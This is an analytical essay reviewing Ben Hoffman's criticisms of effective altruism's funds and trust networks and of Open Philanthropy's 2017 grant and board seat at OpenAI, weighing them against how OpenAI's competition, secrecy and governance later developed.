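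Hoffman accepted that explanation but objected to the marketing that followed. In early April 2017, Giving What We Can called the funds "the highest impact option for donors" on its website, and later changed this to "for most donors". GiveWell described its own top charities as evidence-backed, thoroughly vetted and underfunded, but did not say they were the best option. CEA had presented the funds as a response to demand, but Hoffman thought it was now using its authority to create that demand.

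The first version of this passage also cited, from memory, a marketing email from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours pointed out that its newsletter had not mentioned the funds, and Hoffman removed the claim and added a note. The mistake is awkward in an essay about checking claims, but the wording on Giving What We Can's website still supports his point.

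Hoffman thought the funds were the last step in a longer change in what the movement asked of people. Giving What We Can began in 2009 by arguing directly for giving a tenth of one's income to fight poverty. Its leaders later decided that other causes, such as preventing human extinction, mattered more, but its public pages still emphasised poverty. With the funds, in his view, the movement was asking donors to trust whomever its leaders trusted.

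Alexander Gordon-Brown pointed out that Giving What We Can's pledge had not mentioned global poverty since December 2014, so leaders who gave to other causes were doing what they asked of others. A shared pledge also let people with different priorities support one another and change their minds without withdrawing. Hoffman replied that in practice the organisation still tended to promise one thing and deliver another. For example, he noted that the movement's online introduction emphasised empirical testing, but its "Donate Effectively" link led to the funds, two of which relied on Beckstead's judgment.

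### Whether a fund asks for more trust than a list

In the comments on *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, one reader saw no significant difference between recommending charities and running a fund that gives to them. The reader argued that both ask donors to defer to experts, and that donors who choose for themselves have only an illusion of control if all their information comes from one source. Hoffman answered that a direct argument for a charity lets people examine the assumptions and disagree, whereas a manager who says "trust me" makes their own character the issue. He was happy for the funds to exist for people who wanted them, and the reader agreed that CEA was probably overselling them.

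A list of recommended charities gives donors more control than a fund does, because they know where their money will go before they give it and can reject one charity without rejecting the rest. The difference matters less for global health, where a fund may support the same charities as the list. It matters most for the long-term future, where donors will probably never see results they could use to judge whether the fund manager chose well.

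A CEA staff member said the organisation had made a case for Beckstead by publishing a list of past grants and writings. Hoffman agreed that the fund's page and the launch post were clear, but thought that newcomers attracted by talk of testing and audits would not expect to end up at such a fund. He suggested that CEA argue for work on the far future without relying on the case for fighting poverty.

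Hoffman's other remedies follow the same principle. He wanted organisations to keep their projects narrow and ask for trust in each one separately. If Giving What We Can's leaders no longer believed in its original purpose, he thought they should tell its members why and offer the name to someone who did. He also wanted at least one fund to have a manager from outside the movement, such as Chris Blattman, a development economist who runs randomised trials. He praised Charity Science, which had tried raising money through grant applications and stopped when the results were disappointing.

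A year after the essay, a LessWrong commenter looked for the funds' track record and found only lists of grants and their amounts. When asked, CEA pointed to the same pages. A year is too short to judge many grants, but as the commenter noted, CEA could have said what it expected the grants to achieve and when it would check.

Other readers thought the opening about Madoff would make the essay sound like an accusation of fraud, though some found it a helpful explanation. One reader had written detailed responses to the essay and run a meetup partly inspired by it, but reported in 2019 that all they later remembered was that GiveWell was like a Ponzi scheme and that this was bad. Hoffman replied that no technique for simplifying ideas could achieve more than such an engaged reader could alone. He pointed out that hospitals and the Apollo programme had depended on people sharing detailed models,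 so the problem was not hopeless. But his milder phrase about leverage would have made the same argument without the opening about Madoff.

### The same concern in the rationalist community

A later commenter on Hoffman's essay applied its argument to rationalist organisations. Between 2017 and 2020, the commenter had recruited for a secret research programme at MIRI without being allowed to know the details or having the technical skill to judge them. They had trusted MIRI because of co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's philosophical writing. They still thought this was an unusually good reason to defer, but wished they had made the choice more deliberately. They also thought the Center for Applied Rationality should have offered to give away its name in 2016, when it began to present its teaching as a way to reduce existential risk.

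*On the construction of beacons* warns more generally about growth. A friend's marketing strategy for a project worried Hoffman, and he compared the danger to an anglerfish, which attracts its prey with a light. He was sure that something like this was common, but not sure of the details. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay connected it to complaints about Intentional Insights, a group that promoted rationality to a wide audience, and asked whether a partial understanding of an idea is better than none.

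*Money can't buy the smile on a child's face as they look* adds an example from AI. Its author had heard rationalists mention Anthropic several times and assumed it was a safety organisation run by rationalists, not a company building some of the most capable models. The author also accuses effective altruism of "double spending" its credit. People gave money because they trusted GiveWell's research, and the movement then cited those donations as a further reason for trust.

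One LessWrong reader replied that a simpler history explains most of this: GiveWell's founders found good health charities, decided that other work mattered more, and moved to Open Philanthropy to do it. Another reader agreed that effective altruism had become a "deferral network", but said that deferring had felt sensible to members. In the early years, people who called themselves effective altruists were very likely to be sincere and serious, so helping them looked like a good way to help the world. The label became less informative as the movement grew, but people kept relying on it. This reader had seen people campaign for Carrick Flynn, a candidate for Congress, knowing only that he was an effective altruist. The account supports Hoffman's description of the result, though it could have happened without anyone planning it.

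### Villagers and werewolves

In May 2019 Hoffman wrote several essays on why groups find it hard to assign credit and blame honestly. *Blame games* examines the coalitions that form when some people produce things together and others try to take them. A follow-up describes a "pecking order", in which people near the centre take from those further out and use some of the proceeds to keep their power. People in the middle go along because they benefit in the short run.

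Hoffman's *Towards optimal play as Villager in a mixed game* takes its terms from the party game Werewolf, in which a few players are secretly werewolves who kill the villagers while everyone argues about whom to vote out. Villagers need accurate information and werewolves need confusion, so Hoffman uses "villagers" for people who try to make things clear and "werewolves" for those who obscure them. He thinks elite culture mostly teaches people to play as werewolves. He writes that villagers can often leave werewolves alone, and that they need to learn to identify fault without assuming that it must lead to blame and exclusion.

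Commenters disputed the labels in the LessWrong discussion of *Drowning children are rare*. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor, asked how anyone could be sure they weren't unknowingly a werewolf. A commenter who defended the idea said that probably nobody at GiveWell saw themselves that way, but that most people care more about avoiding blame than about making clear who deserves it, and that this is enough to produce the behaviour. Another called the comparison misleading, because people who obscure things are not secretly working together and do not do it all the time.

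The reader who had remembered only the Ponzi scheme feared that people would now remember only that werewolves are bad and should be hunted. The reader preferred to ask how a community could discourage misleading behaviour, since almost everyone does it sometimes. This is a better way to put the question, and it fits Hoffman's own wish to avoid scapegoats. People must still point out particular cases, as the reader accepted, but they can call a claim misleading without deciding what kind of person made it.

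## The grant to OpenAI and the charge that OpenAI raised the danger

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old. Open Philanthropy had never made a larger grant, apart from its support for GiveWell's top charities. Hoffman thought the money would increase the danger from advanced AI. He wrote two essays about OpenAI that April and discussed the grant again in *Effective altruism is self-recommending*.

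### What the grant was for

OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it chose. Holden Karnofsky would join its board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership more than on the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, good basic research, and the study of future policy problems.

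Open Philanthropy reasoned that only a few organisations outside universities and governments were trying to build "transformative" AI, roughly AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, fitted that description best. It thought that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also hoped to make safety research more respectable, which was needed at the time. One reader of Hoffman's essay reported that most machine-learning researchers regarded people who feared superintelligence as cranks, though another said colleagues at a machine-learning start-up took the problem seriously.

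Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. At least two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers. Both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it singled out OpenAI and DeepMind, but it did not say which ones. Hoffman found the ties worrying because he saw no clear case for the grant. He wrote that nepotism was not his main objection, since people who share values often become close.

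### A race or a distraction

OpenAI's main strategy was to hire leading researchers, have them do capabilities research and publish the results. In his longer essay on the subject, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman pointed out that nobody knew whether such research led towards superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He therefore considered both possibilities.

If it did, OpenAI made a race with DeepMind more likely. DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous, but it could no longer do so once it had a credible rival. Each team trusts itself more than the other, so each may skip safety work to avoid finishing second, and any sign that one is rushing alarms the other. Hoffman expected alignment to be harder than making AI more powerful, so rushing would hurt safety most. By publishing its results, OpenAI would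 also help groups that cared less about safety than either laboratory did.

This argument is strongest for a "fast takeoff", in which an AI passes some threshold and then improves itself faster than people can respond. Hoffman accepted that people might have plenty of time to correct mistakes if progress stayed gradual.

Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's research did not lead towards superintelligence. In that case, publishing it was a public service, but presenting it as a route to safe superintelligence was harmful because OpenAI would draw money and talent away from groups that worked directly on alignment, such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI combined. It would also take up time Karnofsky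 could have spent on other alignment work.

Hoffman did not doubt the sincerity of OpenAI's staff. He called Christiano, a former housemate, one of the most careful thinkers he knew on AI safety. But he could not see why one organisation should do both kinds of work. He had talked to many people in the field who tried to make a good case for OpenAI, but none would say that they themselves thought the original plan was a good idea. He added that he would not be surprised if his view changed a lot after he published the essay.

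Some readers defended the plan. One thought the greater danger was a single company or government with a monopoly on AI, which OpenAI might help prevent. Another argued that secrecy also encourages races, because a team that suspects its rivals of hidden progress will start a secret project too. The two sides disagreed about which danger is greater. More laboratories make it harder for one owner to dominate, but they also make it harder for all of them to slow down. Hoffman was worried about an AI that nobody controls, and preventing a monopoly does little to reduce that danger.

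### The price of a board seat

OpenAI's backers had promised $1 billion, so some people thought $30 million, or 3% of that, was a low price for a board seat. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued the opposite. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else in return for the seat, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public endorsement of OpenAI as a safety organisation.

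Commenters proposed other explanations. The blogger Aceso Under Glass suggested that OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice enough to give him the board seat for free, and charged for it only to make it easier to refuse other organisations. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had not necessarily received the money pledged to it, so $30 million might be a large share of what it could spend. The grant might also be a three-year trial that could lead to more funding.

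Aceso Under Glass also objected that Hoffman had treated the grant entirely as social manoeuvring and had assumed, without evidence, that supporting one organisation lowers the standing of others. It added that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it did not obviously need anyone's endorsement.

Hoffman answered that he would not have suspected a hidden downside if OpenAI had only asked Karnofsky for advice, but a donation in exchange for a seat was a transaction. He was thinking of someone who, a year later, would find OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants, hear no clear criticism from the other grantees, and conclude that everyone approved. He also noticed that most of the alternative explanations implied that Open Philanthropy had misled the public about its reasons. As for the pledges, if the grant was large by OpenAI's standards, it would expand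 an organisation he thought was increasing the risk.

The commenter was right about the pledges. OpenAI (2024) disclosed that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk had urged the founders to announce $1 billion so as not to sound "hopeless". On those figures, Open Philanthropy supplied about a fifth of the donations. Fortune (2026) puts the nonprofit's 2018 expenses at $51 million, so $10 million would have covered about a fifth of that year's costs.

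Hoffman's inference is therefore unsupported, because it assumed a low price. His other objection, that the money helped OpenAI grow, becomes stronger. That objection never depended on the price, as Aceso Under Glass had told him.

The origin of the deal also counts against his reading. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing the larger grant. OpenAI may still have welcomed the endorsement, but it did not begin by offering a board seat in exchange for it.

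### Buying control

In *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, Hoffman made a different argument about the seat. He argued that anyone who buys control of an organisation is claiming better judgment than the people running it. He thought Open Philanthropy was betting that Karnofsky knew better than OpenAI's founders and so could persuade OpenAI "not to destroy the world".

But the founders knew about the problem. Musk had praised *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, and had given $10 million for safety research through the Future of Life Institute. Sam Altman had written two blog posts about the risks and asked a former director of MIRI for comments before publishing them. Hoffman granted that Karnofsky had studied the arguments for longer and in more depth. He also agreed with Open Philanthropy that researchers close to building superintelligence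 should not publish everything. But he asked why Open Philanthropy had not bought a seat for Bostrom, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky or the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Hoffman suggested that Karnofsky ask Good Ventures for the money to start his own organisation if he thought he should direct safety research.

Hoffman thought Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board contradicted its usual reluctance to become a grantee's main funder, which came from a fear of distorting the grantee's decisions. The contradiction is smaller than he thought. Open Philanthropy worried about grantees that had nobody else to answer to, and OpenAI had other donors and directors. The seat also gave Open Philanthropy only one vote, not full control, so to justify it Open Philanthropy needed to believe only that Karnofsky would improve the board's decisions. It still had little evidence for that beyond its own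 confidence in him.

### Competition and secrecy after 2017

Hoffman's warning about competition has held up well. OpenAI became a major rival to DeepMind, and people who had left OpenAI founded two more competitors. OpenAI had set up a for-profit subsidiary by 2021, and Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to OpenAI, Musk left in February 2018 saying that Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build one. He later founded xAI. In 2021 Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

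Hoffman was wrong about which of his two possibilities was likelier. OpenAI's research led to the general-purpose language models behind ChatGPT, so it is hard to argue that the work had little to do with more powerful AI. Open Philanthropy's forecast that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important was better than his. But Hoffman thought OpenAI did the most harm if its work did contribute to more powerful AI, so his mistake does not count in OpenAI's favour.

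He had also suspected that long-term safety organisations would find it harder to raise money. Funding for the field grew instead, and Open Philanthropy was one of its largest donors. His worry about talent seems better founded, since many alignment researchers now work at the companies that build the most powerful models. It is much harder to say whether those researchers would otherwise have joined independent groups or never entered the field.

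His objection to open publication became outdated. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its size or how the company had trained it. The founders had anticipated this. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, told Musk in an email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that "Open" meant sharing the benefits, and Musk replied "Yup". In 2017, one reader of Hoffman's essay had already heard from OpenAI employees that the company was less open than its name suggested.

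By 2023, though, OpenAI had published the research behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, which showed other laboratories how much language models improved with size. Some of the harm Hoffman feared from openness could therefore have happened before OpenAI became secretive. Secrecy also did not stop the race, because competitors could by then hire experienced researchers and raise billions of dollars.

### What happened to the seat

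Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021 over a conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had disclosed their relationship in 2017. Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, took the seat.

Little is public about what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for the grant, wrote briefly on the EA Forum that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to prove what difference a director makes, and that he was unsure what anyone could legally disclose. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but Moskovitz did not name any.

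In November 2023 the board, including Toner, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Fortune (2023) cited anonymous sources who said that safety was central to the dispute, and that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to bring products to market. Testimony at the 2026 trial focused more on honesty. According to Musk's lawyer, Toner, Sutskever, former director Tasha McCauley and former technology chief Mira Murati testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman rejected that assessment and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

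Altman returned within days, on condition that a new board replace the old one. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not keep him out once most of the staff threatened to leave. This fits Hoffman's description of the board seat as a "small and ill-defined improvement". Still, for a few days it seemed quite possible that Altman would not return. If he had stayed out, people would probably now say the grant helped a safety-minded board remove a chief executive it did not trust. The outcome alone is a poor guide to whether the bet was reasonable in 2017.

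OpenAI's nonprofit still has formal control of the company. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the October 2025 restructuring preserved this control and left the nonprofit with shares worth about $130 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the change with oversight conditions, while acknowledging concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pointed out that Altman was chief executive of both the nonprofit and the company it oversees. The lawyer asked whether Altman could fire himself, and Altman answered that he had "no present intent of doing so."

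### OpenAI without the grant

Moskovitz also answered the charge that the grant had helped to create the danger. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". After reviewing correspondence from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that without it OpenAI would most likely have raised more money sooner and created its for-profit arm earlier. He remembered Altman's invitation as friendly and without pressure. He was sceptical that the partnership had sped up AI development and hoped it had slowed it down.

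OpenAI had existed for more than a year when it received the grant, so Moskovitz is right that the grant did not create it. But Hoffman's complaint was that the money and the endorsement made OpenAI stronger, and Moskovitz's case against that is weaker. He suggested that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the $1 billion its first backers had pledged, but most of that money never arrived. Altman testified that Musk stopped giving $5 million a quarter after the founders' talks about control failed in 2017, which left OpenAI close to running out of money. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, then raised about $50 million from donors. The $10 million a year from Open Philanthropy must have been useful during this period.

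The grant's effect on the pace of AI is still uncertain. It could have paid for experiments that OpenAI would otherwise have postponed. It could also have delayed the search for investors, whose money later paid for much larger experiments. Moskovitz doubted that a laboratory short of money needs a breakthrough to survive. As a board member at Vicarious, another AI company, he had seen investors put in money because they liked the story and saw smaller signs of progress. He has the advantage of access to the people and letters involved, but he is also defending his own grant.

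Judging OpenAI as a whole requires a larger guess about what would have happened without it. The same researchers might have gone to Google and had more computing power there. Google might have used a longer lead to proceed carefully, or another start-up might have attracted the same investors a year or two later. Hoffman's charge is strongest if DeepMind would have kept its lead, and weakest if somebody else was about to do the same work. Hoffman warned of the competition that followed, but the fact that it happened doesn't show how much of it OpenAI caused.

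### How later writers used the essay

Several later posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum link to *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. A 2018 post is about economic incentives for laboratories to collaborate, and one from August 2020 is about whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally increase the risk of human extinction. People who discussed that question in 2020 disagreed about what to compare OpenAI with, and some already thought OpenAI had improved by becoming less open. *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, from October 2021, scored highest of the posts that link to the essay.

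By March 2024, a writer on the EA Forum had cited the essay and asked what the movement should change in response to Altman's "revealed priorities". Some critics treated the grant as a test of judgment and wanted everyone who had recommended it kept away from decisions about AI safety. Others replied that the grant was meant to influence OpenAI's governance, and that punishing people for bets that fail would teach funders to avoid risks worth taking. Hoffman had asked in 2017 how good people trying to solve a problem had ended up paying for something likely to make it worse. Removing the people who recommended the grant would not answer that question, and they know the most about how the decision was made.
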